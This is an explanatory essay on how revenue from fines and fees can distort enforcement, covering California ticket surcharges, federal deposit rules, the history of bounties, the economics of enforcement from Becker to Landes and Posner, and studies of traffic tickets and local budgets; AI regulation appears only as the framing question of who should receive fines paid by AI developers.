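# How fines and fees can distort the aims of the government that collects them, and what this means for AI regulation

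## Fines, fees and where the money goes

Governments collect fines from people who break rules and fees from people who need a licence, a permit or a public service. A speeding fine is meant to make drivers slow down, and an application fee is meant to cover the cost of reading the application, but both also raise revenue. The body that gains from this revenue is often the one that decides how many violations to look for and how hard to pursue each one, so it has a reason to enforce for money as well as for safety or justice. Legislators face the same problem if they let a regulator fine AI developers, because they have to decide who receives the money.

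The money from an ordinary California traffic ticket can go to many recipients. Santa Cruz County Superior Court's form *Why is Your Bail or Fine So Much?* (2023) gives the example of a violation with a base fine of $35, for which the driver pays $243. Most of the difference comes from penalties that the state legislature has attached to every fine. These add $29 for each $10 or part of $10, so a $35 fine is treated as $40 and the penalties come to $116. A 20% surcharge and some flat charges make up the rest. The table below matches the court's amounts with the destinations that the California State Controller's Office lists in its *Trial Court Revenue Distribution Guidelines* (2026).

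| Part of the bill | Amount | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Base fine | $35 | City $26.41, county $7.89, court automation $0.70 |
| State penalty | $40 | 70% to the State Penalty Fund, 30% to the county's general fund |
| County penalty | $28 | County funds for courthouses, fingerprint systems, crime laboratories and the like |
| Court construction penalty | $20 | State fund for court buildings |
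| DNA penalties | $20 | DNA identification funds |
| Emergency medical penalty | $8 | County fund for emergency care |
| State surcharge | $7 | State general fund |
| Conviction assessment | $35 | State fund for court buildings |
| Court operations assessment | $40 | State fund for running the trial courts |
| Record-keeping charge (drivers with tracked prior violations only) | $10 | The court that handled the case |

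The city of Santa Cruz, whose officer wrote this ticket, gets about 11 cents of each dollar the driver pays. The courts get roughly $106 for buildings, daily operations, computers and records. This is a little awkward because a court also decides whether the driver owes anything. But nearly all of the money goes into statewide funds, and only $10 stays with the court that heard the case.

Two drivers can pay the same total for the same violation and have their base fines go to different governments, because the recipient depends more on the officer's employer than on the offence. Kern County Superior Court's *Where the Money Goes* explains that the base fine generally goes to the city if a city officer writes the ticket and to the county if a county officer does. If the Highway Patrol, a state force, writes it, the city gets most of the base fine for tickets written inside city limits, and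 the county gets it for tickets written elsewhere.

### What counts as a fine

A fine is a payment that an authority imposes for breaking a rule. If a regulator or civil court imposes it, rather than a criminal court, lawyers usually call it a civil penalty. A fee is a payment for a service, a licence or the cost of being supervised, and the payer owes it whether or not anyone broke a rule. In *Fees, Fines, and Penalties* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the examples of fees for national park entry and drug applications.

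The useful test for telling a fine from a fee is whether the money depends on somebody having broken a rule. Court surcharges have features of both. California's $40 court operations assessment pays for a service, but only a convicted person owes it, so it creates the same incentives as a fine. Official labels are a poor guide. California's "fee" for attending traffic school equals the full bail for the offence, and GAO found penalties for breached Homeland Security bonds listed in the federal accounts under two headings that described them as fees.

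Forfeiture is the loss of money or property through seizure or default, as when a defendant skips a court date and loses bail. Restitution is compensation to a victim. In California, a restitution order repays a particular victim for a particular loss, while a restitution fine goes into a state fund for compensating victims. When a defendant pays in instalments, the money goes to the victim with a restitution order before any fine or surcharge. California legislators restated that priority in a 2025 law, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Revenue Distribution Training* (2026).

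### Four places a payment can end up

Retention is the share of a fine or fee that stays with the body that imposed it, or with the government that controls that body. The incentive to collect is most direct when the agency itself keeps the money. In California, for example, any government department that refers an unemployment-insurance offence to a prosecutor receives half of any criminal fine. Half of one penalty for possessing untaxed cigarettes with intent to sell goes to the local prosecuting jurisdiction to cover the cost of prosecution. An agency in this position can pay for more work by winning more cases, and it has less reason to choose a warning or an order to fix the problem over a payment.

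More often the money goes to the government above the agency. A police officer in Santa Cruz gets none of the $26.41, and the officer's department gets none unless the city passes it on. The pressure on police has to come from someone, such as a mayor or finance director, who wants more revenue and controls the police budget. The strength of that pressure depends on how much the city keeps, which varies a great deal from place to place. According to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, an Indiana city keeps 25% of the court-costs fee on a typical ticket if it has its own municipal court and 3% if it doesn't.

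A third destination is a public fund outside the control of whoever wrote the ticket. The $7 surcharge on the Santa Cruz ticket goes into a general fund, the common pot of public money that a legislature divides among uses. The California legislature has earmarked most of the other charges on the bill, which means it has reserved them in law for a stated purpose or agency. An officer gains nothing obvious when a ticket funds a DNA laboratory or an emergency room. But legislators may be tempted to pay for a programme by adding to the price of a ticket instead of raising a tax.

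California's red-light ticket looks like a case of this. According to NBC Bay Area's *California Drives Up Traffic Fines with Fees Earmarked for Projects*, the total rose from $103 in 1993 to $340 in 2003 and $490 about a decade later, while the base fine for most violations did not change. The increase came from charges added to the base fine. San Diego Superior Court's *How the Amount Due Is Calculated on Citations* (2023) shows a $100 base fine for running a red light becoming $486. CBS News' *How California quietly adds hundreds in hidden fees* reports that a driver named Kris Kahrs was billed that amount after a camera recorded her in April 2025. By then, the state auditor had criticised the charges as "seemingly arbitrary" and asked legislators to reconsider the whole structure.

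The tickets have not even raised money dependably. CBS News found that revenue from them had fallen year after year, and the auditor attributed some of the unpaid fines to the burden they place on drivers. California's programmes for collecting court-ordered debt of all kinds took in $912.6 million in 2024–25 and ended the year with $5.4 billion outstanding, according to the Judicial Council of California.

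Earmarks also restrict spending less than they appear to. If fines bring a laboratory an extra $1 million, the legislature can cut the laboratory's ordinary budget by $1 million and spend that money elsewhere, so the fines in effect go to the general fund. California legislators evidently had this in mind when they let cities and counties add $100 to certain disabled-parking penalties. They required that the money improve enforcement of those parking rules and not replace existing local spending on parking enforcement.

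Paying fines to victims does the most to separate penalties from government revenue, because no public budget grows. It doesn't suit every offence, because someone has to identify the victims and measure their losses. That is fairly easy after a burglary and much harder when a driver runs a red light and hits nobody. Some laws split the money instead. When a California worker sues an employer over certain labour violations on the state's behalf, 35% of the civil penalty goes to the worker and 65% goes to the state labour agency to spend on enforcing labour law and educating employers and employees.

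### The federal default

Federal agencies in the United States start from a stricter rule. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, in the U.S. Code's *Custodians of money*, requires an official who receives money for the government from any source to deposit it in the Treasury "without deduction for any charge or claim". The agency cannot take its costs out first, and Congress funds it separately. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2006), a legal decision about a road-safety agency, the Government Accountability Office concluded that even restitution ordered by a federal court had to go to the Treasury's general fund, not to the agency.

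The Congressional Research Service, in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, places the act among the statutes through which Congress controls spending. That seems the best way to understand it, because the act keeps decisions about public money with legislators. It may also stop agencies from enforcing the law for profit, but that looks more like a welcome side effect than the main purpose.

Congress can make exceptions and has made many. GAO's *Federal Fees, Fines, and Penalties* (2016) sets out the range:

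- Certain financial regulators pass civil penalties from banks and similar firms to the Treasury, as the default rule requires.
- The Food and Drug Administration's prescription drug fees support the related programme, but only after Congress appropriates them.
- The National Park Service can spend its fees without any further vote.
- The Drug Enforcement Administration's fees for its diversion control programme fall under a mixture of these arrangements.

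Under the looser designs, an agency can spend its collections immediately, so it can respond faster when its workload changes. An annual vote, however, gives Congress a regular occasion to review the money. GAO presents this as a trade-off and doesn't say which is better.

Agencies can keep some fines as well as fees. Federal fines and penalties totaled more than $83 billion between 2010 and 2015, according to a House report described in *Report Summarizes Agency-Imposed Fines and Penalties*. Agencies sent some of this money to the Treasury, transferred some to other agencies and kept some. State agencies commonly keep such money, according to *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Lemos and Minzner, 2014), a law review article on why public enforcers pursue money. Some agencies use a revolving fund, an account that receives their recoveries and pays for further enforcement.

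### From bounties to salaries

For much of American history, the money went straight to individual officials rather than to institutions. Prosecutors earned a fee for each defendant convicted, according to the book jacket quoted in New Books Network's *Against the Profit Motive*. The book, by the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo, describes how salaries replaced such payments between 1780 and 1940. The chapter titles in *Against the profit motive* (Parrillo, 2013) refer to "tax ferrets" in state and local taxation and "moiety men" in federal taxation, a moiety being a share of the proceeds.

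In *Against the Profit Motive*, Parrillo distinguishes payments for services that people wanted from payments for services that they resisted (reviewed in Ariens 2014). He calls the first kind facilitative payments, such as what a settler paid an officer for legal title to federal land. The second kind, bounties, rewarded officers for doing something to an unwilling person, such as catching a fugitive or prosecuting a suspect. The government usually paid these.

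Fees for services people wanted had serious defenders. Boston Review's *Against the Profit Motive* quotes Adam Smith's argument that courts funded by fees would compete for cases through "superior dispatch and impartiality". That argument depends on competition, but the settler had no alternative because only the federal government could grant the land. Critics in the early nineteenth century complained of monopoly prices. They also objected that officials who funded themselves escaped the legislature's control, and that public servants should not be chasing customers.

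Many of these fees nonetheless survived until the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. By then people complained instead that fees made officials too generous. Officers who earned money by granting land had granted it liberally, which suited people while land seemed plentiful. Once people came to see land as scarce, so that one claimant's gain was another's loss, Congress wanted officials who would refuse more often, and paying salaries instead of fees was one way to get them.

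Governments abandoned bounties for a different reason. An officer who earned more by finding more violations tended to apply the letter of the law without mercy, and sometimes committed fraud. According to Ariens, Parrillo argues that this damaged the cooperation on which a democratic government depends. People facing a bounty hunter grew suspicious of the government that sent him, and bounties became a less effective way to collect taxes and customs duties. Unlike an objection to corruption, this one would apply even to an officer who brought only accurate charges.

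### Who actually gains

Paying officials salaries removed their personal stake in fines and fees. The Supreme Court added a constitutional limit for judges in 1927, when it held in *Tumey v. Ohio* that a judge with a financial interest in the outcome violates the defendant's rights, as the Reason Foundation recounts. But bonuses and targets can bring back personal incentives. Ariens gives the example of staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs who received bonuses for meeting performance measures while some veterans did not get timely care.

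An agency's budget can rise with its recoveries even if its lawyers earn flat salaries. Lemos and Minzner argue that scholars overlooked this because they looked only at how individuals are paid. They also argue that an agency may seek money it cannot keep. Dollars are easy to count and to compare from year to year, while the value of an order to change a business practice may take years to show, if it ever does. In 2011 the Massachusetts attorney general's office reported more than $400 million in recoveries and savings on a budget of $37 million, and described this as a return on investment of about ten to one. An agency could still take pride in such figures under a rule that sent every dollar to the treasury.

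The government as a whole gains from a fine even when the official and the agency get nothing. For the federal government, fines bring in little compared with other revenue. The Treasury recorded $22.2 billion in fines, penalties and forfeitures in fiscal 2017, under 1% of total receipts of $3.3 trillion, though GAO says the fines total is incomplete. It's hard to imagine Congress pressing a regulator to collect more fines for such a small share of revenue. A small city with a busy road can rely on fines far more, and the council that needs the money also employs the officers who write the tickets.

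## The economic argument that fine income distorts enforcement

The economic theory of enforcement began by treating the money from fines as an advantage. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. The questions sound odd, but police and courts cost money, and past some point it costs more to stop another offence than the offence would have done in damage. Becker looked for the policy that minimises the total loss, L, which he wrote as the sum of three parts:

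L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

O is the number of offences, and D is the net damage they do, meaning the harm to victims minus the gains to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with p, the probability that an offence leads to a conviction. The last part is the cost of the punishments, where f is what a punishment costs the offender and b is how much society as a whole loses for each dollar the offender loses. For prison, b is greater than 1, because the prisoner loses freedom and earnings while taxpayers pay for the guards. For a fine, b is about 0, because somebody else receives what the offender pays, and the only loss is the cost of collection. A fine therefore deters people at almost no cost to society.

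Becker's rule for the size of a fine follows from this. Suppose that convicting offenders costs nothing, so that only D is left to minimise. D is smallest when people commit exactly the offences that benefit them more than they hurt others. A government can bring this about without knowing anyone's gains by setting the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it) equal to the harm from one more offence. A driver with a 10% chance of paying $1,000 faces an expected fine of $100. If speeding does $100 of harm on average, a driver rushing a sick child to hospital will still speed, but most drivers who are merely impatient will not.

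The economist David Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count*, finds this plausible for speeding, but he calls the rule only a first approximation because enforcement costs something. In one of his examples, each offence costs its victim $1,000, and catching and punishing the offender costs half the amount of the penalty. A $1,000 penalty leaves 100 offences a year and a $1,100 penalty leaves 50. The 50 offences that the higher penalty stops were worth slightly more to the offenders than they cost the victims, so stopping them loses at most $5,000. But the higher penalty saves $22,500 on enforcement, because there are far fewer people to punish. The best fine in this case is higher than the harm, but in other cases it can be lower, if offences are expensive enough to prevent.

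Becker also saw that a government can save on police by raising fines. Someone who is indifferent to risk treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a 10% chance of losing $1,000. A city could therefore cut detection by nine-tenths, multiply the fine by ten and deter the same people. At the extreme, it would set enormous fines and employ almost no police. In practice, few offenders could pay such fines, and Becker suggested that judges and juries might refuse to convict if punishments became very severe.

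Becker argued that fines could replace other remedies. In antitrust cases, courts often order a company to stop what it is doing. He thought such orders, and breaking companies up, would be unnecessary if the government charged each company for the full harm it did. The company would then stop on its own, unless it gained more from the conduct than everyone else lost.

### Friedman's objection

Becker's model assumes that receiving fine money doesn't affect the recipient's behavior. Friedman attacked this assumption in a 1999 article, *Why Not Hang Them All*, and *The Case Against Efficient Punishment* gives a shorter version of his argument. He compares punishments by their total cost to everyone, including the offender, for each dollar of deterrence. An execution costs about a dollar, because the criminal loses his life and the hangman's salary is trivial. Prison costs much more than a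 dollar, and a fine costs nothing. By this measure, a government should use fines wherever it can and find ways to extract value from offenders who have no money.

Larry Niven's 1967 story "The Jigsaw Man" follows that logic. In it, the state takes the organs of the criminals it executes. The criminal is no worse off than under an ordinary execution, and patients who need transplants are much better off. But everyone who might need a transplant has a reason to support the death penalty for more crimes, and by the end of the story it applies to dangerous driving. Friedman once proposed making convicts work off their fines. His opponent replied that when colonial powers in Africa wanted a road, they found an excuse to convict some local people and sentenced them to build it.

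His modern example is civil forfeiture, which lets American police take property they link to a crime without convicting the owner. A driver is carrying $50,000 in cash for a down payment on a house. An officer finds it, assumes it is drug money and seizes it. The driver can go to court to get it back, but then the police will bring drug charges, so the driver has to win two cases.

Friedman argues in *A Different Argument Against the Death Penalty* that people tend to decide badly when somebody else bears most of the cost. Prison is expensive, which gives a government some reason to hesitate before it locks people up. A fine removes that reason and adds a reason to punish. Friedman's cases illustrate the argument but don't show how often this happens. They all involve too much punishment, but a government that wants money may also punish too little.

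### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 drivers a month could save time by breaking a traffic rule. The value they place on that time is spread evenly from $0 to $500, and each driver breaks the rule if the time is worth more than the expected fine, x. There are then 1,000 − 2x violations a month. Assume for now that catching drivers costs nothing.

When the expected fine is x dollars, there are 1,000 − 2x violations, so the government collects x(1,000 − 2x) dollars. It collects nothing if the fine is zero, and nothing if the expected fine is $500, because at that level nobody breaks the rule. Raising the expected fine by a dollar changes revenue by about 1,000 − 4x dollars, so revenue rises until the expected fine reaches $250 and falls after that. At $250, there are 500 violations and the government collects $125,000.

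That calculation leaves out the harm from a violation, which should determine the fine under Becker's rule. If each violation does $400 of harm, the right expected fine is $400 and 200 violations remain. A government that maximises revenue chooses $250 and allows 300 more. This is under-enforcement, meaning less enforcement than would best balance the harm prevented against all costs. If each violation does $100 of harm, the right expected fine is $100 and 800 violations remain. The same government still chooses $250, which is over-enforcement because it deters 300 drivers who would have gained more from breaking the rule than the $100 of harm they caused.

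The table shows the results of different fines. Net benefit is the drivers' gains minus the harm to others. The fines cancel out, because the government receives what the drivers pay.

| Expected fine | Violations | Revenue | Net benefit if harm is $400 | Net benefit if harm is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 800 | $80,000 | −$80,000 | $160,000 |
| $250 | 500 | $125,000 | −$12,500 | $137,500 |
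| $400 | 200 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| $500 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Society loses $22,500 in either case. In the $400 case, the 300 extra violations are worth an average of $325 each to the drivers, so they do an average of $75 more harm than good. In the $100 case, the 300 deterred trips were worth an average of $175 each, so the average loss is again $75. In both cases the government collects $45,000 more than it would with the right fine, so nobody could tell from its accounts whether it was tolerating danger or punishing drivers who did little damage. If the harm were $250, the fine that raises the most money would also be the right one.

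A government that seeks revenue from fines also needs violations to continue. If each violation did $500 of harm or more, the right policy would be to deter every driver, and the government would collect nothing. An enforcement contractor can have the same incentive. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, a paper on paying people to monitor others, builds on the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's 1980 point that an enforcer who earns money from each detection may refuse to monitor intensively, because strong deterrence would reduce that income.

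Few real officials care only about revenue. An official who values a dollar of revenue half as much as a dollar of net benefit would set the expected fine at $325 when the harm is $400 and at $175 when the harm is $100. Each fine is halfway between the right fine and the revenue-maximising one, but the loss is $5,625, a quarter of what it is when the official cares only about revenue. The loss in this example grows with the square of the error, so a weak interest in revenue does little damage compared with a strong one.

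The example shows over-enforcement only if the drivers' gains count as benefits. Friedman counts offenders' gains like anyone else's, but he notes that the economists George Stigler and Gordon Tullock would have given them no weight. On their view, if catching drivers is free, the government should deter everyone whether the harm is $100 or $400, and a government seeking revenue always enforces too little. That seems right for burglary but is harder to accept for a parking rule, or for any rule that forbids some harmless conduct because nobody could draft it precisely.

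Fine income can also undermine Becker's premise that fines use up no resources. *Law Enforcement with Rent Dissipation* models officials who use up resources competing for shares of the proceeds. It then makes sense to set fines partly to reduce the revenue they compete for. Suppose the contest wastes a tenth of all revenue in the driving example. When the harm is $100, a higher fine would bring in more revenue, so the best expected fine drops to $62.50. The best expected fine rises to $437.50 when the harm is $400, because a higher fine then brings in less revenue.

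### Which offences an enforcer pursues

Police and regulators usually cannot set the fine. The legislature does that, and they choose where to spend their time. Imagine an agency that could spend its next hour in any of these ways:

- Inspecting trucks and ordering the owners to repair faulty brakes, which prevents $220 of harm and brings in nothing.
- Looking for drunk drivers, which prevents $200 of harm and brings in $100 in fines.
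- Checking parking meters, which prevents $100 of harm and brings in $300.

An agency that cares about harm and keeps none of the fines will inspect trucks. Suppose instead that it keeps a share s of the fines and values a dollar in its own budget as much as a dollar of harm prevented. The hour is then worth $220 to the agency if it inspects trucks, $200 + $100s if it looks for drunk drivers, and $100 + $300s if it checks parking meters. The agency switches from trucks to drunk drivers once s passes 20%, and to meters once s passes 50%. A real agency would shift gradually, because the easiest meter violations run out. But it would still give up truck inspections first, because they lead to repair orders, which earn it nothing at any value of s.

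Lemos and Minzner argue that an agency may behave as if s were above zero even when the law lets it keep nothing, if its managers like to report large recoveries. The example also assumes that the agency could do all the useful work within its existing budget. If it is short of money, a share of the parking fines might pay for hours of truck inspections that would otherwise not happen. The strength of this argument for retention depends on whether the agency spends the money that way.

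### Paying enforcers by results

The best-known economic case for letting enforcers keep fines is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which aimed to prevent bribery. Suppose an offender faces a $1,000 fine and the officer who catches him earns nothing extra by reporting it. Any bribe below $1,000 leaves both of them better off, and the law loses much of its force. If the officer instead receives the whole $1,000 on conviction, no bribe can leave both of them better off.

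Becker and Stigler proposed extending this principle to private individuals and firms, which would investigate offences, catch the offenders and prosecute them. An enforcer who won a case would keep the entire fine, and one who lost would pay the defendant's legal expenses, which would discourage weak cases. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly proposes large cash bounties for competing private enforcers, partly because police officers tend to protect one another.

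*Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, by Nuno Garoupa and Klerman, describes how England had something like this system for centuries. Private informers prosecuted many minor offences, such as illegal exports, and often received half the fine. The law forbade them to settle privately with the accused, but many did, because a settlement between half the fine and the full fine left both sides better off. The worst problems arose when the monarch gave one person the sole right to prosecute an offence. Complaints of blackmail against one such enforcer, Sir Stephen Proctor, grew so serious that James I imprisoned him in the Tower of London. Competition among informers helped somewhat, because notorious offenders would refuse to pay off one informer when another could still prosecute them.

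This history supports Becker and Stigler's claim that a gap between the fine and the reward invites bribery. It also shows that too high a reward can lead enforcers to arrange offenses. A 1744 law paid ten shillings to anyone who turned in a beggar, while the beggar spent only a few days in a house of correction. Some enforcers paid people to commit vagrancy and split the reward with them.

William Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private enforcers would enforce the law too much even if they were honest. They start from Becker's point that high fines save on police. Suppose that an offence does $100 of harm, and the government sets a $10,000 fine with a 1% chance of conviction so that it can employ few investigators. A private firm would earn $10,000 per conviction, so competing firms would hire investigators until the average conviction cost them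 that much. If the chance of conviction rises to 5%, the expected fine rises from $100 to $500, and society also bears the cost of the extra investigators. The legislature can weaken the firms' incentive by cutting the fine, but then it loses some of the savings on police.

A single private enforcer would do less damage than many competing ones. Each small firm ignores that its work deters offenders whom other firms could have caught, much as each fishing boat ignores its effect on the stock of fish. A monopolist takes this effect into account and holds back to preserve its supply of offenders, as the government does in the driving example. Landes and Posner find that even a monopolist enforces too much for the fine it faces. The driving example can produce too little enforcement because whoever wants the revenue also sets the expected fine. In Landes and Posner's model, a legislature sets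 the fine in society's interest and can raise it if enforcement is too weak. Raising it would not help if offenders couldn't afford to pay more.

A government could also tax what enforcers collect, but this would bring back the bribery problem that Becker and Stigler set out to solve. If the fine is $1,000 and the enforcer keeps $400 after tax, any bribe between $400 and $1,000 leaves both the enforcer and the offender better off. Letting enforcers keep the full fine leads to too much enforcement, and letting them keep less makes bribery attractive, so adjusting their share alone cannot fix both problems. Penalties for bribery can make it less attractive, but Landes and Posner point out that such penalties would also weaken the case for replacing public enforcers.

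They think that limits on public budgets make sense for the same reason. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, had told Congress repeatedly that an extra dollar of enforcement would bring in far more than a dollar of tax, but Congress would not give it the money. A private enforcer would keep expanding until the last dollar of enforcement raised only a dollar of tax. A tight budget keeps the IRS well short of that point. The IRS did pay informers at the time, but no more than 10% of the additional tax.

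Another advantage of public enforcement is that officials can ignore some violations. Almost every rule forbids some conduct that the people who wrote it did not want to stop. Police overlook trivial traffic offences, and building inspectors ignore violations of rules that would otherwise make it impossible to build in a city. An enforcer whose income came from fines would bring every profitable case. But public officials' discretion also lets them pursue their political opponents and leave their friends alone. Landes and Posner accept that private enforcement would end this abuse, because the reward for a case would not depend on the defendant's politics.

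An enforcer paid for each conviction could invent an offence, entrap someone or wait for a criminal to finish a crime that carried a larger fine. Landes and Posner saw no good reason to expect more of this from private enforcers than from public officers, and argued that a false case usually costs more to prove than a true one. They seem to underestimate the risk to defendants who can't afford a lawyer, since a false case against them may be cheap to win. The rule that a losing enforcer pays the defendant's costs would help only defendants who fought the case.

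Their conclusion was also narrower than the disagreement might suggest. They compared private enforcement with the best possible public enforcement, and said this did not establish a case for public enforcement as it exists. Public enforcement falls short of the best possible when, for example, a city sets its ticketing policy to balance its budget.

### Governments that want revenue

Later economists dropped the assumption of a well-meaning government. Garoupa and Klerman (2002), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government*, modelled one that mainly seeks to maximise its revenue. They found that it enforces the law too aggressively against minor offences, such as parking violations, and too weakly against major ones, provided that offenders can afford the fines. The same pattern appears in the driving example, where the revenue-seeker enforces too much when the harm is $100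 and too little when it is $400.

The equations in their later article on corruption show why. A well-meaning government weighs the harm from offences against the offenders' gains and the cost of enforcement, while a revenue-seeking government subtracts the cost of enforcement from its fine income and ignores the harm.

Enforcement costs change the numbers in the driving example but not the pattern. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and each percentage point of detection costs $1,000 in patrols and cameras. The revenue-seeker now chooses an expected fine of $225 instead of $250. The right expected fine falls to $350 when the harm is $400 and to $50 when the harm is $100, because some violations are no longer worth the cost of preventing. The revenue-seeker therefore still under-enforces when the harm is $400, though by a little less than before, and over-enforces by more when the harm is $100. The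 $225 figure assumes that the government collecting the fines also pays for the patrols. If the money came from another budget, the revenue-seeker would choose $250 again.

Yahagi and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Law enforcement with rent-seeking government under voting pressure*, examined whether elections keep a revenue-seeking government in check, using a two-period model in which voters judge the government on its record. In the model, elections improve policy by leading the government to enforce less against minor offences and more against major ones. The effect is stronger when the government values holding office, cares about the future and has to give up little fine income to win re-election, but even then it may not be enough to keep the government in check. For offences of middling seriousness, elections can lead the government to pander to voters and adopt a policy that is worse for society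 than maximising revenue.

Some of the distortion in enforcement against middling offences comes from electoral politics rather than fines. Langlais and Obidzinski (2017), in *Law enforcement with a democratic government*, studied parties competing for votes and found no distortion for minor or major offences. For offences in between, the winning party spent too little on enforcement. Their result assumes that enforcement costs rise in a straight line and that potential offenders' characteristics are spread evenly, much as the driving example assumes about the value of drivers' time, so the exact boundaries between minor, middling and major offences shouldn't be taken too seriously.

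These models show what a government would do if it wanted revenue, but not how much real governments want it. Voters can discipline a government over its fines only if they notice them, and the people who pay have the most reason to notice. Economists have looked for the revenue motive in traffic tickets, where many of the drivers who pay live and vote elsewhere.

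## Traffic tickets and city budgets

### Outsiders and voters

A police officer who stops a speeding driver can usually choose between a warning and a fine. In Massachusetts, the choice depends partly on where the driver lives. Makowsky and Stratmann (2009), in *Political Economy at Any Speed*, examined two months of traffic stops in 350 of the state's municipalities. Drivers had about a 30% chance of a fine in the town where they lived and voted, while drivers from other states had a 66% chance. Local police also set fines 4% higher for people from other towns, and 12% higher for people from other states, than for residents.

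This gap might exist even if towns didn't want the money, since visitors may drive faster than locals and officers may go easy on neighbours. The towns' finances are better evidence of a revenue motive. Massachusetts limits how much a municipality can raise from property taxes unless its voters approve more in a referendum. Where voters had refused, local police were 26% more likely to fine a driver they stopped, and 38% more likely if the driver came from another state. Police in towns with less property tax revenue also fined drivers more often and for larger amounts.

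State police officers, who don't work for the towns and aren't responsible for their budgets, showed no such pattern after the failed referendums. If the towns that rejected tax increases had more dangerous drivers, state police should have fined more people there too. But Makowsky and Stratmann compared different towns over a short period, and a town that refuses higher taxes may also have different roads or want different things from its police.

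Local drivers, unlike outsiders, can sometimes vote against whoever ticketed them, because many American counties elect a sheriff to run their police. Su and Buerger (2025), in *Playing politics with traffic fines*, followed 57 California counties over four election cycles and found that traffic fine revenue per resident was 9% lower in years when the sheriff faced an election. The drop was larger when the race was competitive, so it is probably not a coincidence. It also fits Yahagi and Yamaguchi's model, in which elections restrain enforcement against minor offences. Writing fewer tickets before a vote isn't obviously an improvement, though, because the sheriff is responding to the election and not to safer roads.

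### After a bad year

If police write tickets partly for revenue, they should write more of them when other revenue falls. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) tested this by comparing yearly changes in revenue per resident with yearly changes in tickets in North Carolina counties between 1990 and 2003. The controls included tourism spending, arrests, the number of police officers and the share of adults registered to vote, according to the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank. Tickets rose in the year after revenue fell, but they did not drop in the year after revenue rose.

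According to the paper, as quoted in the University of Chicago's press release *Study: When local revenue falls, traffic citations go up* (2009), when revenue fell by one percentage point in the 96 counties covered, tickets rose by about 0.32 percentage points the following year. At that rate, a county that lost 10% of its revenue would write about 3.2% more tickets the following year than it otherwise would have.

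The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 6.4%, which describes a change in growth rates. Suppose a county's revenue is falling by 5% a year and its tickets are growing by 2.5% a year. If the fall becomes 10% steeper, revenue falls by 5.5%, half a point more. Ticket growth then rises by 0.16 points to 2.66%, which is 6.4% faster than before. The Reason Foundation reports this as a 6.4% increase in tickets after a 10% decrease in revenue growth, which many readers will take to mean an effect about twice as large as the real one. A 2006 draft of the paper put the effect at 0.38 instead of 0.32, according to TheNewspaper.com's *Study: Traffic Tickets Rise as City Income Falls*.

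Garrett and Wagner argue that the lopsided response shows a revenue motive. It suggests a ratchet, in which each bad year adds tickets that the next good year doesn't remove. But the counties seem to have held back in normal times and turned to tickets when short of money. If they had already been collecting as much as they could from drivers, they could not have collected more after a bad year.

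North Carolina's local governments don't keep the fines, which is a problem for this account. Garrett and Wagner start from the observation that the municipality issuing a ticket often keeps the money. *We are NOT Ferguson* (Denning, 2015) explains that the state's constitution has sent fines for breaking state penal laws to the public schools since 1875. The money stays in the county where the offence happened. *Locally-Collected Fines & Penalties* (Millonzi, 2011) says a local government can deduct what it spends on collecting a fine but not what it spends on enforcement, so a city can't use speeding fines to pay for the patrol that caught the speeder.

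Court costs don't help the city much either. They came to $190 for a typical traffic case in 2015, and $127.05 of that went to the State Treasurer as part of the main court fee. Another $7.50 went to retirement and insurance benefits for law enforcement, but one extra ticket would have almost no effect on the benefits of the officer who wrote it.

When the city of High Point installed red-light cameras, North Carolina's legislature had already declared that a camera violation would not count as an offence under state penal law. The state's Court of Appeals still held in 2006 that the penalties belonged to the schools, according to the UNC School of Government's *Locally-Collected Penalties & Fines*. Cities can keep some parking penalties if they give up the option of enforcing the parking rule as a crime.

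One possible reason tickets rose after revenue fell is that counties still gain from fines despite the earmark, because they spend less of their own money on schools when fines bring in more. The John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank, considers such earmarks nearly meaningless. Tom Davis, a county commissioner, replied that this one still deters corruption in law enforcement. Both could be right, since a county's finance director may gain from a fine when its police chief doesn't. Another possible reason is that an economic downturn both reduced revenue and changed how people drove or what the police did. The North Carolina data aren't enough to separate these explanations, so the study is weaker evidence about revenue retention than its frequent citation suggests.

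California counties do keep a substantial part of traffic fine revenue. Su (2020), in *Taxation by Citation?*, reports that the state gets roughly 50%, the county 40%, and cities and other programmes 10%. Using data from 2004 to 2015, Su found that a ten-percentage-point loss of tax revenue raised traffic fines by 40 to 42 cents per resident the next year. In a county of a million people, that would be a little over $400,000. As in North Carolina, fines did not fall after revenue rose.

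Su measured fine revenue, which can rise even if officers write no more tickets. For example, the state or a county can add a surcharge, or a court can collect old debts more aggressively. The study also covers only one set of rules for dividing the money, so it can't show what counties would do if they kept less of it.

By contrast, a study of California cities found no significant link between reliance on fines and three measures of financial health (Singla, Kirschner and Stone, 2019, as described in Mughan, 2020, *Municipal Reliance on Fine and Fee Revenues*). This may be because California cities keep so little of each traffic fine that tickets are a poor way to close a budget gap.

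### Who keeps the money in Indiana

Researchers can only learn how keeping ticket revenue affects a government by comparing governments that keep it with similar ones that don't. Indiana has cities of both kinds. In *Does revenue-motivated policing alter who receives traffic citations?*, Mughan and Singla (2023) used the state's court records to see how each kind responded to a loss of property tax revenue.

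They also wanted a better measure of financial need than a fall in revenue. If a mayor cuts taxes because residents want to pay less, revenue can fall without leaving a hole in the budget. The losses from Indiana's property tax caps are a better measure. The state caps the tax on each property at a share of its assessed value: 1% for a person's main home, 2% for other homes and farmland, and 3% for most other property. Suppose a main home is assessed at $200,000 and the taxes of the city, county, schools and other local bodies add up to $2,300. The owner pays only $2,000, and the local governments lose $300 between them.

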